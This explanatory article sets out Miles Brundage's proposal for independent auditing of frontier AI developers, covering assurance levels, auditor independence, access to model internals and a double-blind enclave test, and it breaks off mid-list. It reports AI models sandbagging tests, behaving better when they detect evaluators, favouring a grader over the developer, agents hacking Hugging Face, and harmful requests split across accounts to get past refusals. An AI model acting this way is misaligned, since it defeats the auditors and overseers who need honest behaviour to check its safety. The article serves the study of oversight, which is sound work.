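# Miles Brundage's case for independent third-party auditing of frontier AI

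## Why does Miles Brundage say AI companies should not check their own safety claims?

The companies that build the most capable AI systems mostly test those systems themselves, write up the results and decide what to publish. Some invite outsiders to help with the testing, usually under contracts whose terms the public never sees. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who spent more than six years at OpenAI, thinks this arrangement cannot last. He wants independent auditors with access to confidential information to check the companies' safety and security claims, much as accountants check a listed company's books.

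His proposal covers frontier AI, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as general-purpose AI whose performance is no more than about a year behind the best available.

Brundage saw how an AI company reports on itself while working at OpenAI. His earlier career included a doctorate at Arizona State University, research at Oxford and work at the US Department of Energy, according to his October 2024 post *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*. At OpenAI he became head of policy research and then senior advisor for AGI readiness, which concerned how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence. His teams started OpenAI's external red teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its flaws. They also led work on the company's first system cards, which are documents describing a model's properties and risks.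 In 2025 he co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that launched in January 2026 to promote auditing of companies like OpenAI.

### What counts as an audit

Brundage uses a vacuum cleaner as an everyday example. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) quotes him as saying that independent laboratories have tested the vacuum's battery against safety standards so that it does not catch fire.

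An evaluation measures some property, such as how hot the battery gets when a laboratory runs it for a thousand hours. Verification checks whether a claim is true, such as a statement on the box that the battery stays below a certain temperature. "Assessment" can mean either or both.

In a product audit, the auditors visit the manufacturer, read confidential design files and test records, compare them with the promises on the box, and judge the manufacturer's working practices against a standard. In a frontier AI audit, the auditee is an AI developer, and the promises concern safety and security. The auditor must come from outside the company and see non-public information. Many existing tests meet one of those conditions, but when Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field at the end of 2025, they concluded that auditing in their full sense did not yet exist.

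### The 2020 report

The proposal grew out of a criticism of ethics principles, which more than 80 organizations working on AI had published by 2020. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) objected that such principles are not binding and that outsiders can rarely tell whether a company follows its own. They pointed out that air passengers trust the technologies, laws and institutions surrounding a manufacturer rather than its publicity about safety.

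Brundage and his coauthors wanted developers to make verifiable claims, which outsiders can check against evidence instead of taking on trust. Outsiders can't check "We take privacy seriously," but they could check "We did not train this model on customers' emails" if someone independent were able to inspect the training data.

Brundage and his co-authors, who came from 30 institutions including OpenAI and Google, proposed ten mechanisms for making claims checkable. The institutional mechanisms were third-party auditing, red team exercises, bounties for finding bias or safety flaws, and sharing information about AI incidents. The software mechanisms were audit trails that record how developers built and used a system, research on interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), and machine learning techniques that protect privacy. The hardware mechanisms were security features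 in AI chips, precise measurement of the computing power used in a project, and public funding for academic computing power so that universities could test industry's claims.

"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" made a cautious recommendation on auditing. It called for a coalition of stakeholders to form a task force "to research options for conducting and funding third party auditing of ...", but did not yet call for anyone to be required to conduct audits.

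They had reasons for going slowly:

- Developers hold trade secrets, personal data and systems that criminals could misuse. These are fair grounds for keeping outsiders out, and also a handy excuse for evading scrutiny.
- The field had no established techniques for auditing AI.
- Licensing auditors looked doubtful, because AI methods and uses vary so much. A narrower license for one specialty might work better.
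- Somebody would have to pay, whether the audited companies, the large firms in the industry or the taxpayer.

The paper also left open who the auditor would be. It could be a body with government-backed powers to punish, several government agencies, or a private expert organization. The paper even counted a company's own internal audit, provided the company published at least some of the results.

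### From studying audits to demanding them

By the time Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, he had become warier of people who judge their own employer. He wanted to publish more freely and be less biased. He conceded that working at the company had surely influenced his analysis, and he thought people were right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. He was talking about policy research, but the point readily applies to safety testing, because the staff who write a system card work for the company that wants to sell the system.

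In the same post he tied careless behavior to a lack of verification. Companies assume that competitors will cut corners, cannot check whether they do, and cut corners too. He wanted to learn how a company could show that it was safe while protecting valuable intellectual property. The six research interests he listed, from forecasting to the economics of AI, did not yet include auditing.

Brundage developed the idea further in June 2025. *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* argues that governing frontier AI requires three things: standards for safety and security, incentives for developers to follow them, and evidence that they do, which auditing would provide.

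In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage says the institute's task is to make third-party auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal", and he cites the 2020 report as an early clue to the plan. That report covered AI of every sort, including self-driving cars, medical systems and search engines, and called for research into options. By 2026 Brundage has chosen one. He no longer accepts internal audits and wants outside auditors at every frontier developer to examine the company as a whole as well as its products.

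It is harder to say how many others want the same. *Frontier AI Auditing* has 48 authors, but only Brundage, the corresponding author, necessarily agrees with every claim in it. The obstacles of 2020 also remain. The urgent challenges that Brundage and colleagues list include a shortage of qualified auditors, weak incentives for companies to take part, and methods that are not ready for the most demanding audits. Since 2020, the main change has been that Brundage thinks there is less time. In 2024 he expected dozens of companies to have systems capable of catastrophic harm within a few years at most, which leaves little time for a slow-moving task force.

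Brundage calls AVERI a think tank that works on standards and policy and runs a few pilots to show what is possible. It does not intend to become an auditing firm. By August 2026 it had carried out a pilot involving Google and endorsed the bill that became Illinois's AI audit law, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

At its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought to cover 14 staff for two years. It accepts API credits (free use of a company's models) from frontier developers but no cash, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026), a summary of an interview with Brundage. Brundage says that Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered credits and that no single donor supplies most of the money. Some current and former employees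 of frontier companies give cash as individuals.

So does the AI Underwriting Company, a specialized insurer that writes AI standards and wants auditors to check compliance with them. Two of its people also co-wrote the 2026 paper. AVERI therefore keeps more distance from AI developers' money than from businesses that would gain if audits became routine, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

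### Commercial pressure, and what happened at Boeing

If a company's safety team finds something worrying a week before a launch, the company must judge whether its own product is too risky to ship while it is trying to ship quickly and stay ahead of competitors. Brundage and colleagues argue that this conflict puts pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early. Internal checks can fail even when everyone acts in good faith, because close-knit teams talk themselves out of doubts and insiders often lack the range of expertise to foresee what a general-purpose system will do once the public has it.

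There is little direct evidence for this premise from AI. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. But these cases don't show how many of the same problems the companies' own staff would have caught with more time, or whether commercial pressure was the reason they had not. For that part of the argument, Brundage and his co-authors rely on examples from other industries, the strongest of which is aviation.

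Aviation leaders pressed for federal safety rules in the 1920s because fear of crashes put people off buying tickets. The system that developed over the following decades combined official approval of new designs, mandatory accident reports, government research and sometimes criminal charges, and it produced an exceptional safety record. Then the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gradually handed more of the checking to manufacturers. By the time of the 737 MAX, according to Brundage and colleagues, Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

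Some Boeing employees had the job of representing the FAA's interests inside the company. In internal surveys, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure from management, and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. A 2020 US law limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened whistleblower protections.

The survey results are stronger evidence here than the 96% figure, which counts parts but gives little indication of which ones were dangerous. As the premise predicts, people who were employed by a company but had a duty to the public felt pressured. An AI developer's safety team is in much the same position, with far weaker rules to support it.

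The comparison with aviation only partly applies to AI. Aircraft engineers work to mature standards and crashes are easy to count, whereas the science of AI safety is young and a dangerous model may do no visible harm for a long time. Aviation's safety record also comes from several protections working together, so outside inspection can't be credited with all of it. And the FAA's role should worry supporters of auditing a little. The authors themselves draw the lesson that an overseer that depends on the company for its expertise ends up approving whatever the company wants, and that a private auditor can fail in the same way.

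### Why not simply publish everything?

Brundage and colleagues favor making AI companies disclose more to outsiders, but they think disclosure will not be enough. Some details should stay secret, because a developer that explains exactly how its safeguards block help with a biological weapon also shows attackers what to get around. Other details are safe to publish, but readers without training cannot interpret them. An auditor deals with both problems by reading all the information in confidence, interpreting it, and publishing a conclusion that other people can use.

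Brundage and his coauthors expect more to be hidden from outsiders in the future. Companies may use their most dangerous systems only internally, where the public cannot test them. More capable models may also perform badly on purpose during a test, which would mislead a tester who sees only their answers. Yet at the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as an ordinary user.

Brundage and his co-authors say that legitimate secrecy falls well short of explaining how little developers publish about outside tests of their systems. Some system cards mention outside testers without naming them. A disclosure law could fix much of this without auditors. The case for auditing rests on the information that companies can't reasonably publish, and on the need for someone to check that they have published the rest.

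### Rivals, buyers and insurers

Brundage wants auditing to be universal because developers compete with each other. A company that delays a release for extra testing falls behind rivals that don't. It might accept the delay if they did the same, but it cannot see what they do, so it suspects the worst and releases. Its rivals reason the same way, and all of them end up less careful than each would have preferred. An auditor who visits every company can prevent this by reporting which ones keep to the standard. If only careful companies submit to audits, they are at a disadvantage to careless ones.

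This works for a company that prefers to hold back as long as others do. A company that gains from cutting corners even when its rivals are careful needs a penalty, because better information will not stop it. Information can even make things worse, because a credible report that one developer is cheating gives the others a reason to cheat too. Brundage's trio from June 2025 allows for this, since it includes incentives as well as evidence.

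The same problem is harder between governments. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) write in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report that Brundage co-wrote, that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on whether states can verify it. They also expect severe political resistance to detailed regulation of AI in mobile weapons. Brundage argued in a June 2025 post on Iran that an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, would not be enough to prevent international crises over AI.

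A hospital choosing between two AI models can read both companies' safety assurances but has no good way to tell which company did the work behind them. A careless developer can therefore make the same claims as a careful one while spending less on safety. Economists call this adverse selection, where sellers who pay for quality lose out because customers cannot observe it. Insurers have the same problem, and some exclude harm from AI altogether. Brundage and colleagues compare this to the early cyber insurance market, which struggled until standardized security assessments supplied enough data to set prices. Brundage suggested to Kahn that investors might also insist on audits before investing very large sums.

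This is a forecast about what markets would do, and the paper's account of the history of product testing gives some reason to doubt it. Demand for trusted safety labels led many manufacturers to have their products tested, but full participation often took a legal requirement. Buyers and insurers could probably get AI auditing started, but they are much less likely to make it universal.

### If AI is a normal technology

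People disagree sharply about how dangerous AI is, but Brundage maintains that auditing makes sense whichever side is right. If AI is a "normal technology" on the scale of electricity or the internet, auditing it would follow precedent. Whole industries developed to stop electrical goods from causing fires and to protect card numbers online, and the people who built them were not predicting catastrophe. The safety mark of Underwriters Laboratories, an independent testing organization, now appears on about 22 billion products a year. If AI is more dangerous than these technologies, Brundage argues, it is absurd to scrutinize it less than a household appliance.

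He illustrated the point in the launch post with a chart that scores technologies by how much outside scrutiny they receive, with AI far below the rest. The chart is an informal estimate: Brundage asked several AI systems to invent the scoring methods and supply the numbers, and he tells readers not to take the details too seriously. A technology can earn the top score only if governments approve it before release, and he thinks such approval will rarely if ever be the right approach for AI. He also sees in the chart that scrutiny tends to jump after people die, a pattern with better support in the historical record. The United States began requiring approval of new drugs before sale only after a medicine containing sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937.

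The normal-technology argument holds in part, because only some ordinary products face outside inspectors. In the European Union, manufacturers may declare that many of their products meet the safety rules, so long as they test them against agreed standards, keep the documentation and accept legal responsibility. High-risk products need an accredited outside body. Brundage and colleagues describe this mixture as effective. Product testing is also narrower than the auditing of a company. A laboratory that tests a vacuum cleaner's battery does not interview the manufacturer's directors. Someone who thinks AI is a normal technology therefore has good reason to want outsiders to check the riskiest claims, but less reason, on this evidence, to let them read the board minutes.

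Financial auditing is a better precedent for intrusive audits. Independent accountants routinely examine companies' private records and test their internal controls because shareholders have ordinary worries about their money. Supporting deep access to a whole company therefore does not require a belief in catastrophe. It does require a judgment that the stakes justify that access, and people who disagree about AI will disagree about the stakes. Brundage and his coauthors accept this. They write that people who expect faster progress should want outside assessment to strengthen faster too, and they offer four levels of assurance instead of a single kind of audit.

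## What kinds of audit does Brundage propose, and who would carry them out?

An auditor who arrives at an AI company needs to know which dangers to look for, how much of the company to examine and how far to trust what the staff say. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues sort the dangers into four categories:

- Intentional misuse: criminals or governments use an AI system for cyberattacks, weapons, fraud or abusive images.
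- Unintended system behavior: a system does something its developer and users did not want, from deleting someone's files to resisting human control.
- Information security: someone steals user data or a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or tampers with a model.
- Emergent social phenomena: people become emotionally dependent on a chatbot, for instance, or it helps them to harm themselves.

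The list leaves out gradual changes to society, such as people losing skills they no longer practice, because these are hard to link directly to one company's conduct. Brundage and his coauthors tested the list against the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database, a catalog of harm from AI. The four categories covered every incident except those that did not involve frontier AI, such as self-driving car incidents, and those that caused no serious harm, such as invented citations in a book. The test is modest because past incidents can't show whether the list covers disasters that have not happened yet.

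In each category, auditors would check whether the company follows its own policies, the law and industry best practice. There is often little to verify, because company policies fully cover information security but only partly cover the other categories, and many claims about safeguards are too vague to confirm or refute.

### Why audit the whole company?

Brundage and colleagues describe four ways to make what they call an abstraction error, in which a correct finding about one part of a company leads to a wrong conclusion about the whole. For example, an auditor might test a company's chatbot and correctly find it safe, and someone might then wrongly conclude that the company is safe.

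- Portfolio blindness: the auditor examines the best-known product and misses something riskier. AI companies run many models at once, including research models, versions for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public gets.
- Configuration drift: the model stays the same but the system around it changes. An engineer relaxes a filter or connects a new tool, and the audit no longer describes what people are using.
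- Safe parts combined unsafely: a model refuses a harmful request in one chat but supplies the same help in harmless-looking pieces across several accounts. Researchers have demonstrated this, and people have since done it for real.
- Strong product security beside weak protection of secrets: the public service has good logins and monitoring, but the weights sit in poorly guarded storage. A thief who copies them can run the model without any of its safeguards.

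At least two frontier companies have already had AI research secrets stolen. Drift is close to certain, because companies change their systems all the time. It is less clear how often such errors have misled an auditor, since hardly anyone has tried to audit a whole AI company.

The lead auditor would look at computing hardware and governance as well as models. Computing power that a company can't account for may indicate a model it has not disclosed. Interviews about who wrote a document, and under what pressure, help the auditor decide how much to trust it.

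Nobody has a standard method for combining all this into one verdict. Brundage and colleagues want researchers to develop a safety case for an entire company, meaning a structured, evidence-backed argument that the company is safe enough. Until they do, the verdict will depend heavily on the lead auditor's judgment, and two competent auditors could reasonably disagree.

### Four levels of assurance

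Examining a whole company closely is expensive, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The level indicates how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, not how safe the company is. For example, an auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Duration | Can detect | Cannot detect | Estimated cost | Ready when? (January 2026 estimate) |
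|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; hidden systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results; basic security failures | Problems in areas outside the sample; long-running concealment; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
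| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major hidden training runs; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as sabotage of the monitoring or collusion; compromised hardware suppliers | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs and secret systems without safeguards | Completely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

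The authors describe the costs as very uncertain, and their dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assumed that significant investment would begin soon.

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, auditors accept most of the company's statements. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, but still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. At AAL-3, they may examine any system or decision. At AAL-4, they guard against a well-funded, determined cheater, because Brundage and colleagues intend this level for uses such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

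On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed the "Volkswagen problem", named after the carmaker whose diesel cars ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test. An AAL-1 audit could easily miss an AI company that cheated on its tests in the same way.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. A company might count as leading if, within the past year, it had produced a system no more than three months behind the best.

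AAL-1 sets a low standard. Brundage and his co-authors admit that some professions would not call it an audit. It also can't detect gaps between a company's documents and its practice, and the case for outside auditors rests largely on the fear of such gaps. The proposal therefore depends heavily on getting the leading companies to AAL-2.

### Checking one claim at each level

Suppose a company announces that it followed its release rules for a model. The rules forbid release until staff have tested whether the model helps with biological weapons and a safety committee has approved the results.

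An AAL-1 auditor reads the rules and the release paperwork, interviews a few key people and spends some weeks testing the model. The auditor could conclude that the paperwork is in order and that the tests revealed no glaring problem, but would have to trust that the committee weighed the results before approving them.

At AAL-2, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's tests, reads the committee's records, interviews staff in several departments and checks that customers received the same model that the company tested. The auditor can then conclude that the company followed its rules for this release. A dishonest company could still get away with forging the minutes or giving one customer a version that the committee never saw.

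Those tricks are much harder at AAL-3, because the auditor has worked with the company for years, follows the committee's decisions as they happen and can read internal messages about safety. With a reliable record of the company's computing use, the auditor could also say that no other major model had bypassed the committee. At AAL-4, several teams work independently, inspect data centers at short notice and check the chips for tampering. They could be confident in the conclusion even if the company had tried hard to fool them.

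None of this would show that the release rules were good, since a company can follow lax rules perfectly. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to apply outside standards too, but they concede that no generally accepted criteria are detailed enough yet.

### Has anyone done an AAL-2 audit?

By early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an audit under the AAL-2 label, although Brundage and his coauthors had expected the level to be ready by mid-2026. Several audit engagements have partly met the standard.

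In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR worked largely from evidence that Anthropic supplied, some of it confidential. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. METR (2026) reviewed part of a later Anthropic risk report, again using confidential material, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had cited a survey on model use that provided little evidence about the overall risk.

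In summer 2026, METR investigated how OpenAI's AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to MINT Research, but the agreed scope excluded how the behavior arose in training. METR had unusually close access for a narrow purpose, whereas AAL-2 requires months and a broader look at the company.

The best candidate began in October, when Anthropic started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. METR will publish its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). By early December the arrangement was about seven weeks old, so it had barely had time to meet the AAL-2 standard. It could eventually help meet AAL-3 and AAL-4, which require continuous monitoring, because Brundage and colleagues suggest embedded auditors as one way to provide it.

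OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement fell short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge of employee-level access. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that leading AI companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. More engagements should therefore follow, though hiring an auditor does not determine how deep the audit will go.

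### Private auditors under public oversight

Brundage and colleagues want private organizations, both commercial and nonprofit, to do most of the auditing. Governments would set minimum requirements and punish negligent auditors. Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments struggle to recruit and keep enough experts, and to keep up with a fast-changing industry. They also worry that government auditing would further concentrate power in governments, which already regulate AI and make national security policy about it.

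The argument about expertise is weaker than it looks. By the paper's own figures, Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while METR has about 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research, another nonprofit evaluator, has 15 to 20. The equivalent American body has far fewer resources, so the problem may be budgets more than government itself. There are also few frontier developers, and a well-funded public institute could plausibly audit those in its own country. Even a very good institute would not remove the concern about power.

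Brundage gives no argument for his doubt about government approval before release, but it is consistent with the rest of his proposal, in which auditors publish conclusions and customers, insurers and regulators act on them. The drawback is that a damning audit would not by itself stop a release.

The auditors could come from AI evaluation groups, accounting firms, law firms or companies that test computer security by trying to break in. Few organizations have all the necessary skills, so a lead auditor would hire specialists and take responsibility for the result. Frontier AI safety evaluation probably employs only a few hundred people full time. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics and graduate students, who have many of the technical skills and could use the extra income.

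### Who checks the auditors?

Licensing auditors does little good if nobody inspects their work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raised the same concern about an AI accord between the White House and AI companies. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it would benefit from stricter rules about who may audit.

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies. The nonprofit would write standards, subject to final government approval, and accredit auditors. It could inspect an audit by having another team repeat it with the same access. Auditors who did bad work could face fines or lose their accreditation. Brundage likes this hybrid form because it could pay more than a government agency while remaining democratically accountable.

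Accreditation would start with a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with further endorsements in specialties such as biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work on an audit.

The PCAOB's recent history shows the risk of letting one government control an audit oversight body. The Trump administration reconfigured the board with new leadership in February 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) reports, and the board has been resetting its priorities since. Brundage and colleagues want several governments to appoint and remove members of the AI body, and much of its board to come from outside the AI and auditing industries. That would make the body harder for one government to capture, but also harder to set up, because Washington would have to share control over a body that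 affects America's most valuable companies.

Until a law creates such a body, customers, investors and insurers would have to press for good audits. AVERI expects to apply some of this "soft pressure" too. It also helped write AEF-1, the first standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations. Brundage calls AEF-1 an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed gold standard.

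### Conclusions that expire

An audit can go out of date within days, so Brundage and colleagues want its conclusion to lapse when its assumptions no longer hold. Each certificate would name the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the system, and would define which changes matter. If the company made such a change, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until an auditor had reviewed the system again.

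Auditors might examine matters that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review, and software would monitor the system's daily behavior.

The difficulty is deciding which changes matter, because experts have not agreed on a threshold. If it is too low, certificates will lapse every week; if it is too high, the company can change its product substantially and keep the certificate. Auditors also have to keep improving their own methods. AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

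### Keeping auditors independent

In other professions, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of its annual fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could stay under these limits, because they have so few potential clients. A firm with six clients that paid equal fees would get about 17% of its fees from each. They suggest that the limit may have to be higher, or that auditors could take on other kinds of work, though not consulting for the companies they audit.

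People who move between AI companies and auditors would have to wait out a cooling-off period. This could exclude many of the few people who know how to do the job, so recent employees might still do narrow technical tasks under someone else. Lead auditors could not directly hold shares in the company they audit, and other members of the team would have to disclose theirs.

Financial rules don't cover an auditor's social ties. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under accountants' rules. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research center that hosts some of those employees. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic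 movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI.

Gyges also objects that METR is understaffed and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. The second objection is more serious, because even an evaluator that takes no money from a company needs the company's permission to see its next model, and may soften its findings to keep that permission. It is encouraging that Anthropic gave METR deeper access in October after METR's criticism in May. But Anthropic volunteered for this scrutiny, and a more reluctant company might react differently.

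### Who should pay?

Companies usually choose and pay their own financial auditors. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. Enron, an American energy company, hid its debts and collapsed in 2001. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after €1.9 billion on its books turned out not to exist.

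A revenue limit for the whole firm would probably not have helped. Arthur Andersen and EY, which audited the two companies, were global firms with thousands of clients, and neither depended on one of these companies for most of its income. The pressure more likely falls on the partners and local offices who want to keep an important client, so it matters who can dismiss the auditor as well as who pays.

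Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, participants acted as auditors of a supplier's social responsibility. They were more lenient when the supplier both chose and paid them, especially when the evidence pointed to bad practices. They seem to have been returning a favor, since they did not think better of the supplier. Auditors whom the supplier paid but did not choose were no more lenient. An experiment can't fully reproduce a contract worth millions of dollars, but the result suggests that stopping companies from choosing their auditors may matter more than stopping them from paying.

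Brundage and colleagues list several other sources of money:

- insurers
- a funding pool run by a regulator
- business customers in high-stakes industries
- a levy on the whole AI industry
- some mixture of these

Brundage and his coauthors are most interested in having insurers or regulators pay for audits. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it wants an accurate audit, but an insurer that excludes AI from its coverage has no reason to pay for one. They find little evidence on how well any of the alternatives to company-paid audits work and recommend none of them yet, although they wanted progress by the end of 2026. At AAL-3, however, they insist that someone other than the audited company pay.

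MINT Research reports that in August 2026 Brundage suggested pooled industry funding, or a rule under which companies "can pay but not select". He was more confident that the industry needs some explicit policy, because without one it will drift into relying on the audited companies' money and accepting weak standards.

The experiment supports a rule under which companies pay for their audits but someone else chooses the auditor, so no new source of money would be needed. A body like the PCAOB could make that choice, but none exists for AI, and Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own evaluators.

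## How can auditors see enough without exposing company secrets?

An auditor who can only type questions into a model will miss problems that its answers do not reveal. Giving the auditor a copy of the model's weights could expose more of these problems, but the auditor could leak the weights or have them stolen. Sharing training methods and security plans carries similar risks, and companies may worry that an auditor who also works for their rivals will pass on what they learn.

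Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret from the developer. A developer that sees the questions may train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the model may then score well without being any safer. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out that an evaluator who tests a model through the company's ordinary interface sends the company the questions in readable form. Contracts and promises not to keep records reduce the risk, but a mistake can still put the questions into training data. Evaluators could avoid this by running the model on their own computers, but they would need its weights, and Trask and colleagues know of no frontier developer that has handed over its weights to protect a test.

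### What each kind of access reveals

With black-box access, an auditor sends prompts to a model and reads the answers. This shows how the model behaves on the questions the auditor thought of. Brundage and colleagues treat black-box access as the minimum and want companies to allow enough prompts for thorough testing.

Gray-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities behind each word it writes. These show what else the model might have written, so an auditor could discover that the model nearly complied with a request it refused.

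White-box access covers all of a model's internals, including its weights and its activations, which are the numbers it computes as it runs. An auditor can search the activations for signs of deception that don't appear in the model's written answers. Auditors can also fine-tune the model, or train it a little further, to see whether it has dangerous abilities that it normally refuses to use. To study the worst case, they can test "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety guardrails.

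MINT Research describes a July 2026 proposal by Apollo Research for outsiders to examine how a model developed as well as the finished product. Halfway through training, a model might start to scheme (pursue goals it hides from its developers), and the signs might disappear before release. Assessors would test versions saved during training, read the training data and review how the developer responded to warning signs. In one scenario from Apollo's experiments on OpenAI's o3 model, an earlier version put an automated grader's preferences above the developer's 40% of the time, and a later version did so 87% of the time. This shows a tendency growing during training, but it is still a prediction that the signs of such a tendency would then disappear.

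Tests of a model can't show whether managers ignored a warning. To find that out, auditors need incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes, decision logs and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues mention interviews mainly as a way to check information and fill gaps in the records. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, would put interviews first. He told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, because auditors primarily need access to people.

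### The Volkswagen problem

A company could rig its tests, as Volkswagen did. But the "Volkswagen problem" that Rozenshtein and Brundage discussed can also arise without anyone at the company cheating, because a model may detect signs that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported a related effect. Its researchers gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but when the user appeared to work at an AI lab, the models reasoned longer and more critically and gave more cautious answers. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognized the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that newer models no longer do this, which makes the behavior harder to spot.

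The finding complicates audits done inside a company, because the model may behave slightly more carefully with auditors who appear to be staff than it does with the public.

Chiodo proposes sampling the model's behavior when it does not detect an observer. Steinhardt objects that sampling ordinary use does not help anyone anticipate new problems. Apollo Research (2026) argues for white-box access, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. With that access, evaluators could alter the model's activations as it works to suppress its awareness of the test, then see whether it behaves worse. Steinhardt said of the problem, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

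### Clean rooms and refused requests

Companies considering a merger show each other confidential information. They often use a "clean room", an isolated physical or digital space for sensitive documents, and a "clean team", whose members stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues want to adapt these arrangements for AI. Auditors could work on the company's premises or on laptops it monitors. They would sign nondisclosure agreements and face legal and professional penalties for leaks. An AI system could also summarize documents for them, leaving out the sensitive details.

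Another option is to divide the most sensitive information among several auditors so that none sees all of it. This limits the damage from a leak but makes it harder for anyone to notice how risks in different parts of the company combine.

A company that monitors auditors as they work can learn what they test for, so Brundage and colleagues want test environments that the company cannot observe or influence.

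If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and his coauthors want the auditor to count the refusal against it, which is called drawing an adverse inference. They cite the rules of financial auditing, under which an accountant who can't get enough evidence must qualify the opinion or decline to give one. An auditor who could not see a safety committee's minutes, for example, would not certify that the committee had approved a release. An independent mediator would settle disputes about which refusals are reasonable. Adverse inferences will deter companies from refusing access only if the auditor is free to publish the refusal.

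### The double-blind test of Gemini

In summer 2026 AVERI tried a technical way to protect both sides' secrets. It tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap Google model, on questions that Google could not see, while Google kept the model's weights hidden from AVERI. The questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. They came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed, part of the AILuminate safety test run by the benchmarking organization MLCommons.

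The test took place in a secure enclave, which is protected hardware that runs agreed code on data hidden from the machine's other users. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so even the owner of the data center cannot read it. The chip also signs a digital fingerprint of the software it is running, which lets outsiders check that nobody has swapped the program. This check is called attestation.

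Trask and colleagues illustrate the idea with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. Both inspect a simple program, load it into an enclave and enter their balances. The program outputs who is richer and deletes everything else.

Testing an AI model is harder because the code itself contains secrets. The developer may want to hide how it runs the model, and the evaluator may want to hide how it grades the answers. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The full procedure has seven steps:

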